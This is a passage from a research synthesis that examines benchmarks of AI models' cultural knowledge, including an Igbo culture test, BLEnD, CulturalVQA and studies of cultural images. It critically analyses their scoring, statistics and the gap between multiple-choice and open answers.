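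Wu and colleagues classified 102 of the 105 datasets (97%) as majority-focused. The three exceptions, GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and the social-values part of the Korean benchmark KorNAT, all deal with values. For food, dress or manners, no dataset in the sample scored a model on whether it knew how much people within a group differ. The two labellers agreed perfectly on this dimension, which is unsurprising because they relied largely on the scoring rule. Because the label describes scoring, "majority-focused" includes some datasets whose teams collected several people's views when they wrote the answers.

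Wu and colleagues also tried to make a model reflect more of this variety. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model, 1,949 opinion questions about seven Southeast Asian countries. Adding a clause about subcultures and minorities to the prompt reduced the average distance from 0.400 to 0.385, a small improvement. They did not test whether an irrelevant clause of similar length would have had the same effect.

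### Languages and cultures

Bagheri Nezhad argues that the range of languages a model handles is often a poor guide to how well it knows the cultures of the people who speak them. Skill in one language carries over to another more easily when the two share vocabulary or a script and the model's training text covers both well, but none of this ensures that the model knows a local norm or recognises a local metaphor.

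The most direct evidence comes from *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which compared the distribution of models' answers with population surveys and, according to Bagheri Nezhad, found that multilingual ability did not reliably predict cultural alignment. The synthesis also cites Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark. Translated questions can retain the assumptions of the English originals, and models may rank differently when only the culturally sensitive questions count. Another study found that models working in Arabic can prefer names and other entities associated with the West.

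Bagheri Nezhad concludes that multilinguality is necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. The evidence supports "not sufficient", but "necessary" is harder to defend because a model can answer an English question about a Persian custom. English is also the most common language in the datasets that Wu and colleagues examined, appearing in 60 of 105. Multilinguality is more plausibly necessary if competence includes talking to people in their own language, with the right dialect and degree of politeness.

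The divergence also depends on how culture is measured. A study that uses a questionnaire shows that language skill and questionnaire answers can diverge, but knowledge of customs might follow language skill more closely, because text in a language often describes its speakers' customs. Bagheri Nezhad selected representative papers instead of searching systematically, so the synthesis cannot show how often language skill and culture diverge or for which parts of culture.

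### What the counts can establish

Counts like these are good evidence that researchers have relied on countries and languages, have tested some topics far more than others, and have seldom scored models on variation within a group. They don't measure how well models perform. Five datasets on kinship show that few people have tested kinship, but not whether a model can choose the right Chinese word for an older sister. The counts also give the same weight to a benchmark that every developer uses and to one that nobody has run since its publication.

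The labels mostly describe what a test is about, not whether its questions require recall or reasoning. Liu and colleagues come closest to making that distinction, using two terms from public health. A model shows *surface adaptation* if it uses the group's language and can explain what a custom means when asked. It shows *deep adaptation* if it makes decisions as a member of the culture would, without being prompted by a direct question. They found few studies of deep adaptation and none that measured how deep a model's adaptation went.

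Adilazuarda and colleagues report that almost all the studies they reviewed concluded that models favour Western culture or English, or perform better on them. This is substantial evidence about what models produce, but they also point out that a biased answer to a prompt that names no country does not prove the model is incapable of a better one.

Most of these studies also add a country to the prompt and attribute any change in the answer to culture. This is a problem because models also respond to non-cultural cues, as Pawar and colleagues reported. The same sensitivity affects questionnaires. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) describes an experiment in which opinions on value scales shifted as much after meaningless changes of style as after a change of cultural background. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models' answers correlate only weakly with human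 survey responses.

In 2024, Adilazuarda and colleagues found no cultural study that looked inside a model, for example at which words it attends to. Arif and colleagues did this kind of study when they stopped Llama and Gemma from attending to a false norm. Their experiment supports a conclusion about how these two models used a sentence, which classifying datasets could not do.

### The case for proxies

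Adilazuarda and colleagues nevertheless call the use of proxies a "wholly sensible strategy". Culture is too abstract to measure directly, but researchers can write questions about food or religious practice and mark the answers. They accept that comparing one country with "the West" is poor sociology, because the West has as many cultural groups as anywhere else, but defend it as a practical way to show that models represent non-Western practices badly. Bagheri Nezhad similarly describes proxies as "partial windows".

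A partial measure can refute a broad claim. If a model repeatedly fails clear questions about Indonesian food, its developer cannot truthfully claim that the model handles Indonesian culture well. Success on the same questions would not show how well it handles marriage, religion or politeness. A partial measure may still cover most of what matters when the intended use is narrow, as food questions would for a recipe app.

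Tests that focus on a majority culture are still useful for some applications. Wu and colleagues imagine an information kiosk for tourists in Dubai, which should tell women to cover their heads and shoulders in a mosque but need not explain how practice varies between Islamic traditions. But a recipe service in Singapore would serve many users badly if it treated Malay and Indian food as exceptions to a Chinese norm.

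The defence works only if researchers limit their claims to what the proxy covers. Adilazuarda and colleagues ask them to name their proxies explicitly. Bagheri Nezhad also wants them to report who wrote the questions, whether the questions were translated, and which groups within a country they represent. Bagheri Nezhad further recommends combining fixed-choice questions with open ones and review by native speakers.

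Even with better reporting, developers would still not know which proxies to use. Adilazuarda and colleagues knew of no study that had compared how much different proxies matter in an application for users from a particular culture. Researchers would have to observe people using the application, and they might find that some gaps in a model's knowledge matter little because the application supplies the missing facts from its own documents.

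## Multiple-choice and open answers about Igbo culture

A model that picks the right answer from four options may be unable to give that answer without them. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* by asking eight models the same questions with and without answer options. Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with roughly 30 million speakers. Most of the models usually chose the correct option, but a native speaker judged very few of their written explanations correct. The researchers conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching, but their study cannot rule out several other explanations for the large gap.

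### How the Igbo test works

A native Igbo speaker and an Igbo linguist designed and reviewed the 296 questions, using community sources instead of web pages. Other native speakers checked every item, and the team revised or removed any they disagreed on. The questions cover food, festivals and religion, kinship, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Another asks for the lesson of a proverb about a child who hangs his bag where his hand can reach.

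In the multiple-choice form, each of the three wrong options reflects a type of misunderstanding. Some explain an Igbo custom through Western individualism, some substitute a Yoruba or Hausa practice, some generalise about Africa as a whole, and some are just shallow. In the open form, the model is given no options and has to explain its answer in two to four sentences. Uzor and colleagues took the pairing of the two forms from *MyCulture* (2025), a benchmark on Malaysia.

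The team wrote each prompt in three versions: entirely in English, with English instructions and an Igbo question, and entirely in Igbo. For multiple choice, they used all 296 questions and also asked models to answer as particular people, such as a married woman from Imo State. For open answers, they used 59 questions and did not assign personas, which gave 177 answers per model.

One expert linguist, a native speaker, graded the open answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each answer received four scores from 0 to 2. *Epistemic fidelity* is factual and cultural accuracy, where 2 means completely accurate and specific to the culture, 1 means partly accurate or superficial, and 0 means wrong or blank. *Representational richness* is depth and nuance, *linguistic quality* is fluency and grammar, and *pragmatic proficiency* is how well the answer suits the context.

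### Results by model

The models date from 2024 and 2025, except for AfriqueQwen, which its developers adapted to African languages and described in 2026. The multiple-choice figures below include the runs with personas, and the two open-answer scores are averages over all three prompt versions.

| Model | Multiple choice, all English | Multiple choice, all Igbo | Accuracy of open answers (0–2) | Language of open answers (0–2) |
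|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.531 | 1.994 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.102 | 1.740 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.074 | 1.938 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.062 | 2.000 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.062 | 1.932 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.040 | 1.351 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.034 | 0.803 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.006 | 0.689 |

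GPT-OSS 20B's multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of its knowledge. It often reached the length limit while still reasoning, so it left 61% of the items blank. It got 97% of the items it answered right.

The larger models wrote fluently but were nearly always wrong. A fluent but wrong answer typically earned 3 points out of 8, with 2 for language and 1 for suiting the context, so a model could score about 3 with almost no correct content. Gemini's accuracy score was five times higher than the next best, but only about a quarter of the maximum.

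### How large the gap is

Uzor and colleagues report that GPT-OSS 120B scored 89.9% on the full multiple-choice benchmark, while only 3.4% of its open answers were fully correct (six out of 177, counted across all three prompt versions).

Six answers is a small count, so the estimate is imprecise. If all 177 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 7.2%. But each question appears three times, so the answers are not independent. In the worst case, they carry no more information than 59 separate answers, and the interval widens to roughly 1% to 12%. The sample is easily large enough to show a gap between the formats, but too small to rank the middle group of models, whose results differ by only a few answers.

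The two percentages also come from different sets of questions. A fairer comparison would use the same 59 questions, without personas, in both formats. Uzor and colleagues report that multiple-choice figure for two models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the closest figure they report is 89.6%, on all 296 questions without personas.

| Model | Correct option | Fully correct explanation | Fully or partly correct explanation |
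|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% (46 of 177) | 27.1% (48) |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% (4 of 177) | 4.0% (7) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6% (all 296 questions) | 3.4% (6 of 177) | 4.0% (7) |

The last column is derived from the average accuracy scores. GPT-OSS 120B's average of 0.074 amounts to about 13 points over 177 answers. Six fully correct answers account for 12 of those points, which leaves one partly correct answer. Giving credit for partly correct answers therefore hardly changes the result.

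### Recognising an answer and recalling it

People also recognise more than they can recall. Someone who cannot think of an acquaintance's surname may pick it out of a list at once, because seeing the name prompts the memory or because the other names are clearly wrong. So we would expect Igbo speakers to do better when given answer options, and we would not conclude from this that their knowledge was superficial. Explaining a custom is harder still. A person may know that certain children are buried without mourning rites but be unable to say why.

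Luck explains little of the models' success. To score 87% by answering some questions correctly and guessing the rest at random, GPT-4o mini would have to answer about 83% without guessing. However, it may have been able only to rule out the wrong options, some of which look easy to rule out. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family. In one wrong option, people must divide everything into equal individual portions, "disregarding family hierarchies, to promote absolute egalitarianism". A reader who knows nothing about the Igbo could guess that a traditional proverb would not mean this. In English, even the two small models, with 8 billion parameters each, scored over 96%, which also suggests that the wrong options were weak.

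A direct test for this kind of pattern matching would be to give models the four options without the question. If they still chose correctly far more than a quarter of the time, the options alone would be revealing the answer. Uzor and colleagues do not report such a test, but they did shuffle the options. Four models, including Gemini and GPT-4o mini, then scored significantly lower, so their scores depended partly on the order of the options. GPT-OSS 120B's score did not change significantly, so order does not explain its result.

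Some questions may also have been unfair in the open form. A sample question on funerals asks which "of the following criteria" defines a good death. Uzor and colleagues say they asked the same questions without the options. If they kept this wording, the model had to choose from a list it had not been given. They do not say how many questions are phrased this way.

### How strict the grader was

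The grader was instructed to give the lower score when in doubt, and rarely gave the middle score for accuracy. Accuracy and richness scores were identical for all 1,415 graded answers. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer cannot be culturally rich, which is reasonable. But an accurate answer can be brief, and the scale allows such an answer to score 2 for accuracy and 1 for richness.

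The scores for pragmatic proficiency also seem to follow accuracy. GPT-4o mini's average of 1.023 is what it would have earned if its four accurate answers got 2 points each and all the others got 1. The same calculation fits Gemini's average. Three of the four scores therefore seem to depend largely on a single judgement about accuracy, and any error in that judgement would have affected all three.

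Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other seven models' answers. Its grades were close to the linguist's for language but not for accuracy, where Gemini's average score was 0.574 and the linguist's was 0.054. They conclude that Gemini grades too leniently, which is probably true, since it got most of these questions wrong itself. But the gap between a strict grader and a lenient one doesn't show how far off each of them is. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one person makes their conclusions less certain, and they plan a study with two graders.

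### What the English answers show

A model that knows about Igbo culture could still fail the open questions because it cannot write in Igbo. The small LLaMA models clearly struggled with the language. LLaMA 3 8B Lite averaged 3.0 out of 8 in English and 0.0 when it had to answer in Igbo, often because it repeated the same words in a loop.

The English answers rule this out as the main explanation for poor accuracy. The grader classed 93% of the eight models' English answers primarily as hallucinations, meaning invented content, and only 4% as correct. For six of the models, accuracy did not change significantly when the question was in Igbo. The gap between formats is widest in English because multiple-choice scores are highest there.

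The study's statement that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language" is too strong for Gemini, whose average accuracy rose from 0.237 in English to 0.780 when the whole prompt was in Igbo. Unless the linguist graded Igbo answers more generously, Gemini had knowledge that the English questions did not elicit.

### What a human baseline would add

Uzor and colleagues did not give the test to Igbo speakers. If speakers chose the correct option 95% of the time and the grader marked 80% of their explanations fully correct, the models' gap between choosing and explaining answers would be abnormal. That would be a reason to suspect that the models' multiple-choice scores depend on something other than ordinary knowledge. If the grader marked only 20% of the speakers' explanations correct, the problem would lie mostly in the questions or the scale. The speakers should include young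 people in cities as well as elders, because many people have never had to explain the traditions in the questions.

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked at least five people from each of 16 countries or regions about everyday life, such as what snack preschool children commonly eat. On average, the most popular answer to a question got only 3.16 out of 5 votes. People said "I don't know" about once per question on average, and nearly twice in Northern Nigeria. If people disagree about ordinary habits, or don't know the answers to short questions about them, Igbo speakers would probably not explain every ritual and proverb perfectly either.

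The Igbo study is good evidence that a model that chooses the right option may not be able to explain the custom. The models may have relied on cues in the options, partial knowledge or both, but the study does not establish which.

### Everyday knowledge in many languages

BLEnD also has multiple-choice and open questions, but its open questions need only a word or a short phrase. Its 500 question templates cover food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, in 13 languages. A short answer counts as correct if it matches anything a local annotator wrote. Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, which averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English, 51% on Iran in Persian, 21% on Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Models did better in the local language if it had plenty of training text, as Spanish and Chinese do, and better in English otherwise.

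The wrong options in BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are real answers from other countries, so a model cannot rule them out as implausible in general and has to match the right answer to the right country. Models scored higher in this format than on short-answer questions, but they did well on largely the same countries. Across countries, multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.98 with scores on short answers in English. Multiple-choice scores can therefore show which countries a model has the least knowledge of, even if they exaggerate its knowledge of each.

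Some of the wrong answers are more direct evidence of pattern matching than a gap between formats is. GPT-4 associated West Java with *seblak*, a famous dish from the region, and frequently gave it as the answer to questions about food there, even when it did not fit. Reviewers classed 48% of the wrong answers they examined about Ethiopia as stereotypical.

In 2026, many of the same researchers used an extended version of BLEnd for a public competition, described in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026). The competition covered 33 language-culture pairs, and 62 teams submitted final entries. One track asked for short answers in English or the local language, and the other used multiple-choice questions in English only. The results on the newly collected data were as follows.

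| | Short answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best ranked team, average | 59.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt, average | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Best team's highest score | 82.2% (Singapore, in English) | 99.5% (Bulgaria) |
| Best team's lowest score | 32.0% (Morocco, in Arabic) | 87.2% (Saudi Arabia) |

The best team on short-answer questions gave GPT-5.2 passages retrieved from a collection of cultural documents, but its average score only matched that of GPT-4.1 without retrieved passages. The effect of the question's language varied by country. On questions about France, the team scored higher in French (73%) than in English (64%), but on questions about Sri Lanka it scored lower in Tamil (36%) than in English (52%).

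GPT-4.1's scores can be compared across formats for the same place and language. In English, it scored 72% on short-answer questions about Australia and 90% on multiple-choice ones. For Morocco, it scored 43% and 85%. These gaps are large, but much smaller than GPT-4o mini's gap of about 85 points on the Igbo questions, most likely because naming a snack is easier than explaining a ritual well enough to satisfy an expert.

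Scoring rules account for some of the gap here too. Ousidhoum and colleagues accepted a short answer only if it matched a human answer, after adjusting for word endings and accents. They avoided looser matching because similar answers can be culturally different, as with a croissant and cake at breakfast. But when one team had people regrade its Persian answers, the score was 18 percentage points higher than with the automatic method. The difference varies between models, and more generous marking adds little when a model knows few answers. *TARAZ* (2026) reports that Maral-7B, a small Persian model, scored 19% on BLEnD's Persian questions with exact matching and 20% to 22% with methods that compare meanings.

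Results on the original BLEnD questions, which have been public since 2024, are less trustworthy. The best short-answer team scored 97.8% on the questions about Ethiopia in both Amharic and English, while GPT-4.1 scored 35% in Amharic and 42% in English. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on the published data, and the team's retrieval documents could also have contained the answers.

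### When open answers score higher

Removing the options does not always lower a model's score. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared answer formats using ten questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from a questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They told five models to answer as a 52-year-old married man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. Each model answered with the original options, with the options reversed, in its own words when told to take a clear stance, and in its own words when invited to express itself freely. GPT-4o then converted the free answers into survey responses. The researchers checked 200 of these conversions and found that about 96% were accurate.

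A more lenient measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that answers 6 when the survey answer is 8 gets 1 − 2/9, or 78%. On the World Values Survey questions about Germany, asked in German, all five models came closer to the survey when they answered freely than when they chose from the original options. Llama 3.3's score rose from 51% to 87%. The result was less consistent in English, where DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89% to 75%.

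With only ten questions per country, one or two answers can change these scores substantially. Reversing the options lowered GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh, in English, from 85% to 62%. The printed results for Bengali also appear to contain a copying error, because the last three of each model's four scores are identical to its first three in English.

The two results point in opposite directions, but differences between the questions make this less of a contradiction. The multiple-choice Igbo questions include the correct answer among the options, so the model has less to recall. A question about the importance of God has no correct option, and choosing a number forces the model to give an exact position that it might not express in conversation. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), which compared both formats on another set of cultural values, also judged the open answers a more accurate picture of the models'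 values. Researchers therefore have different reasons to use open questions depending on whether they are studying a model's knowledge or the values it expresses, and those studying knowledge should expect lower scores.

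## Naming and explaining what cultural images show

Unlike the Igbo questions, a question about a photograph requires the model to recognise what is in the picture before it can use what it knows. A wrong answer may mean that the model did not recognise the object, lacked the relevant fact, or could not work out what the object meant in that setting. Most tests with images combine these three kinds of failure in one score.

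### CulturalVQA and its scores by topic

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduced CulturalVQA, a benchmark of 2,378 questions about images from 11 countries. Natives or long-term residents of each country wrote the questions to be easy for insiders and hard for outsiders, with answers of about one to three words. GPT-4 graded the models' answers against the human ones.

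GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 61%. It scored 43% on Nigeria and 46% on Rwanda, but 72% on Canada and 76% on Brazil. The leading open model, InternVL 1.5, ranged from 27% on Ethiopia to 71% on the United States. These gaps partly reflect the questions. Awal and colleagues compared people's answers with one another and found agreement of only 56% for Rwanda and 62% for Nigeria, against more than 80% for Iran. Nigerians asked for the local name of a drum, for instance, gave a Yoruba name, an Igbo name and "drums". GPT-4o therefore fell further short of people on Iran, where it scored 57%, than on Rwanda. Its high score on Brazil may be due to questions that needed only a rough idea of what was in the picture.

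Al Nazi and colleagues later cited these results as a sign of "superficial pattern matching", because models scored higher on clothing and rituals, which they call tangible, than on food and drink. Awal and colleagues did not draw that conclusion, and they class rituals as intangible. Their abstract lists clothing among the strong topics, but their introduction lists it among the weak ones. Whether clothing is a strong topic depends on the model. InternVL did best on clothing, whereas GPT-4o scored about 55% on clothing and about 63% on rituals, its best topic.

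Even if the pattern were clear, pattern matching would not explain it. Dishes look as distinctive as garments, and both appear in countless captioned photographs. Awal and colleagues considered three other explanations:

- **Difficulty.** People scored between 71% and 75% on every topic, so the food questions were probably not harder.
- **Training data.** In a sample of 1.3 million items from InternVL's training data, answers about food appeared most often, yet InternVL did worse on food than on clothing.
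- **Mix of questions.** Within rituals and traditions, GPT-4o got 82% to 87% of questions about celebrations right, but only 57% to 59% of those about beliefs and customs. One of the celebration questions asks which holiday season some items belong to, and the answer is Christmas. A topic with many questions like this will look easy.

Comparing question types is a better way to judge the depth of a model's cultural knowledge than comparing topics. GPT-4o correctly named 63% of foods but scored 59% on the customs associated with them. The corresponding scores were 71% and 57% for drinks, and 60% and 40% for garments. These results fit the idea that models name things better than they explain them, but InternVL did better on customs than on names for both food and clothing.

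Scores also depend on who writes the questions. In an early version of the benchmark, GPT-4 wrote them and then scored above 90% on countries such as India and Germany. Awal and colleagues found that those questions needed little cultural knowledge, and turned to human writers. GPT-4o scored 70% on the human-written questions about India.

### Festivals and wildfires

Fire can mean a celebration, a ritual or a disaster, so it is a good test of whether models go beyond the most obvious association. In *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025) showed nine models 77 pictures of fire: 30 of Western festivals, 37 of non-Western ones and ten of emergencies such as wildfires and burning buildings. They asked each model for the name and general category of "the cultural event or tradition shown in this image". Two evaluators checked whether each response relied on generic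 features, such as flames and crowds, or on specific cultural knowledge.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the categories.

| Pictures | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60–100 |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0–100 |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 43 | 29 | 14 | 0–43 |
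| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0–10 |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0–14 |
| Huobajie (Yi people, China) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergencies | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70–100 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to Western bias in the training data. How famous each festival is seems a better explanation, because the models almost never recognised the Scottish festival, and seven of the nine models did better on the Peruvian one. Some errors may also come from the labels. The study treats Guy Fawkes Night and the Lewes Bonfire as separate categories, but the Lewes event is a Guy Fawkes Night celebration.

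The nine models made about ten mistakes in 90 answers on the emergencies, or 11%, and the four open models made eight of them. In the main example, Qwen2.5-VL 72B labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, saying that the flames resembled the traditional bonfires and the event appeared to be a public gathering. But the study's list of errors gives that model's answer as "Burning Man" and the smaller Qwen model's as "Guy Fawkes". The study is also inconsistent about Huobajie, which GPT-4o identifies correctly in an example but never in the scores. The prompt did not ask for reasons, and Yu and colleagues call the printed explanations illustrative, so the explanations are weak evidence of how the models reached their answers.

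The prompt also told the models that the picture showed a cultural event, so a model that recognised a wildfire might still have named a festival because the user seemed to want one. Yu and colleagues chose this wording as a worst-case test, and suggest "What is shown in this image?" as a neutral alternative. If the mistakes disappeared with the neutral question, the cause would be undue deference to the user, but if they remained, the association between fire and festivals would be a more likely cause.

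Ten emergency pictures are too few to establish how safe any one model is. A model that misreads 10% of emergencies would still have a 35% chance of getting all ten right. The festival scores are also imprecise. Every score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of a third, which suggests there may have been only three pictures of it. The study did not test people for comparison, and most people outside south-western China would probably not recognise Huobajie. The study shows that several models from 2024 and 2025 could mistake a disaster for a celebration under a leading prompt, but not how often this happens in ordinary use or whether models treat other symbols the same way.

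### One fact in three forms

A more systematic check is to ask about the same fact in several ways. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses everyday facts from BLEnD's text questions, limited to those whose answers a picture could show. It turns each fact into three multiple-choice questions, as in this example about West Java. The scores are averages for 12 models on all 21,782 questions in each form.

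| Form | Question | Options | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | What is a common snack for preschool kids in West Java? | Toast, candy, mashed potato rice, jelly | 54% |
| Rephrased | For which country or region is jelly a common snack for preschool kids? | Greece, North Korea, Assam, West Java | 52% |
| Image | The rephrased question with "this snack" instead of "jelly", and a picture of jelly | The same four places | 70% |

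Tan and colleagues interpret the lower score on rephrased questions as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But the average score fell by only two points, and three models improved. The rephrased question also reverses the direction of the original and has different wrong options, so it changes the task as well as the wording. Some options marked wrong may also be correct. For example, children in Greece may well eat jelly too. Tan and colleagues removed options that BLEnD also listed as correct, but BLEnD's answers came from a small number of people in each place.

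When models had to name the place, their average score rose from 65% to 77% for the United States but fell from 49% to 35% for North Korea. A likely reason is that models that are unsure guess a well-documented country, such as the United States, rather than one like North Korea.

Models may have scored higher on image questions because the backgrounds revealed the country, rather than because they know more when they see a picture. Tan and colleagues generated the images with a prompt that named both the object and the country. To check whether artificial images were misleading in themselves, they tested three models on 100 facts. The models averaged 76% with photographs from the web and 75% with generated pictures, but this does not rule out an effect of backgrounds, because web photographs have revealing backgrounds too.

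To measure consistency, Tan and colleagues counted how often a model answered both the rephrased question and the image question correctly. Such figures are easy to misread. A model that answers each question correctly 70% of the time will get both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) if its errors are independent, but 70% of the time if it always gets both right or both wrong.

A model that guesses falls between these extremes. Suppose it knows 60% of the facts in any form and guesses among four options for the rest. It will score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% on each form and get both forms right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. So a model can know most of the facts well and still be somewhat inconsistent.

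In the experiment, the models got both forms right 42% of the time on average. If success on one form were independent of success on the other, the average would have been about 37%, the mean product of each model's two scores. The highest possible average was about 52%, because a model cannot get both forms right more often than it gets the harder one right. Success on one form was therefore only weakly connected to success on the other, and some of that connection may exist because certain facts are easy in any form.

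GPT-4o had the highest joint score, at 61%, close to the maximum of 63% set by its accuracy on the rephrased questions. But it also answered 92% of all image questions correctly, so its joint score would have been 58% even if its errors on the two kinds of question were independent. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether its knowledge carries over from words to pictures.

Tan and colleagues also report that the models' two answers agreed 63% of the time. This figure counts two wrong answers as agreement, even when they differed. Their breakdown by topic implies that the models chose the same place about 47% of the time.

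A training experiment suggests that the question format lowered some models' scores. Tan and colleagues trained four models on the rephrased text questions and tested them on image questions from different templates. The average score rose from 71% to 87%, and PaliGemma2-10B's rose from 53% to 93%. The training did not cover the tested questions, so much of the gain probably came from learning how to answer this type of question. If so, PaliGemma2-10B's original score understated what it could already do.

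### Interpreting art by levels

BLEnD-Vis tests whether models know where a thing belongs, but not whether they know what it means. In *VULCA-BENCH*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark built from 7,410 pairs of artworks and expert critiques. It divides the interpretation of art into five levels, adapted from the art historian Erwin Panofsky's distinction between recognising forms, identifying conventional themes and grasping their deeper cultural meaning. A Chinese ink painting of plum blossoms illustrates the levels.

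| Level | Subject | What a viewer might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visual perception | These are plum blossoms |
| 2 | Technical analysis | The artist used ink wash |
| 3 | Cultural symbolism | The blossoms stand for resilience in adversity |
| 4 | Historical context | The painting belongs to the "Four Gentlemen" tradition |
| 5 | Philosophical aesthetics | It has *qiyun shengdong*, or "spirit resonance" |

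Each artistic tradition has its own checklist of 25 to 30 items spread across the levels. The score is the share of those items that a model's critique mentions. In a pilot, five models critiqued 336 works from seven traditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89% of the items at the first two levels and 58% at the other three. GPT-4o had the largest gap, with 87% and 47%, and the gap for the other three models was 31 to 38 percentage points.

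Yu and colleagues conclude that cultural understanding is hierarchical and that the upper levels need a different kind of ability. However, some of the drop in coverage at those levels is normal in writing about art. The experts' critiques covered at least 93% of the points at the first two levels but only 70% to 89% at the upper three, even though they were told to write about all five levels, and the models' coverage dropped much further.

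The scoring method is a more serious problem. A program searches for keywords and their synonyms, so a critique gets credit for mentioning an idea whether or not it applies the idea correctly. When GPT-4o wrote about a Song dynasty landscape, it used the term *qiyun shengdong* twice without saying what in the painting showed it. An expert pointed to layered mist, varied brushwork and empty space. A keyword search can still give GPT-4o credit for the term. It can also miss a good explanation that uses other words, which is more likely with symbolism than with colour. When Yu and colleagues compared the keyword matches with a measure of similarity in meaning, the two agreed on 94% of samples at the lower levels and 81% at the upper ones.

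In a separate pilot experiment limited to Chinese and Western art, GPT-4o covered 99.8% of the points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered all of them. Yu and colleagues attribute these scores to better-developed keyword lists for the two traditions. If so, the scores partly measure the quality of the lists. A score of 99.8% also means that coverage can hardly have fallen at the upper levels.

The individual errors that experts found are better evidence of what goes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook a Dutch market scene from the 1560s for a *vanitas* painting, a later type of picture about the shortness of life, and interpreted it as expressing Protestant anxiety about death. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a Persian miniature for a Mughal one and interpreted it in terms of Hindu mythology. Each interpretation would have been reasonable if the model's identification had been correct. An error at the third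 or fifth level can therefore begin as an error in recognising or dating the object.

### Seeing, knowing and interpreting

To separate recognizing a thing from knowing about it, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, tested 1,090 concepts both by name and by picture. One was the *nadaswaram*, a South Indian wind instrument. GPT-5.2 described 90.5% of the concepts correctly when given only the name, but could name just 44.6% from a picture. This is the reverse of the usual complaint that models can name cultural things but know little about them.

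Defining a word is easier than producing it, so a fairer comparison uses the same factual questions in both conditions, such as where people play the instrument at weddings. GPT-5.2 scored 68% when the question named the concept and 40% when the model had to identify it from a picture. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B fell from 52% to 34%. In Qwen3-VL, the gap between description and recognition widened with model size. From the 4-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version, descriptions improved from 56% to 77%, but recognition only from 35% to 36%.

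Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a similar idea to diagnose individual errors. They ask the model whether the picture shows the correct subject and, separately, whether it shows each of three incorrect ones. If the model answers these questions correctly but still gets the factual question wrong, they repeat the factual question with the subject's name included. A correct answer then means the model contained the fact but did not retrieve it from the picture. They used questions about subjects such as landmarks, celebrities and animals, but the procedure would suit cultural questions too.

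In CulturalVQA, GPT-4o was asked what an item in a picture was a sign of in Nigerian culture. It answered "coral beads", when the expected answer was royalty. It had evidently recognised the beads, so a tester could follow up by asking what coral beads signify in Nigeria. If GPT-4o answered correctly, it would have had the knowledge and either failed to use it or misread the first question. Another answer that was marked wrong may be right. GPT-4o said that Turks drink tea from a tulip glass. The expected answer was a slim-waisted glass, but English descriptions of Turkish tea often call that same glass tulip-shaped.

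Models are also unreliable at recognising less familiar objects. In *Pothen* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, got 42% of the recorded details about cultural objects right. Models may also recognise an object's type but miss what makes it distinctive. In *Polytropos*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models describe 374 museum objects and gave each description to an image generator. Another model identified the correct culture for 55% to 59% of the generated images, compared with 52% of the original photographs, so the descriptions made some objects look more typical of their culture than they were. Curators' descriptions of 230 of the objects failed to convey the correct culture about as often as the models' did, but were less likely to make an object look more typical. They also identified a particular object 33% of the time, compared with 8% to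 13% for the models' descriptions. The curators, however, worked from records as well as from what they could see.

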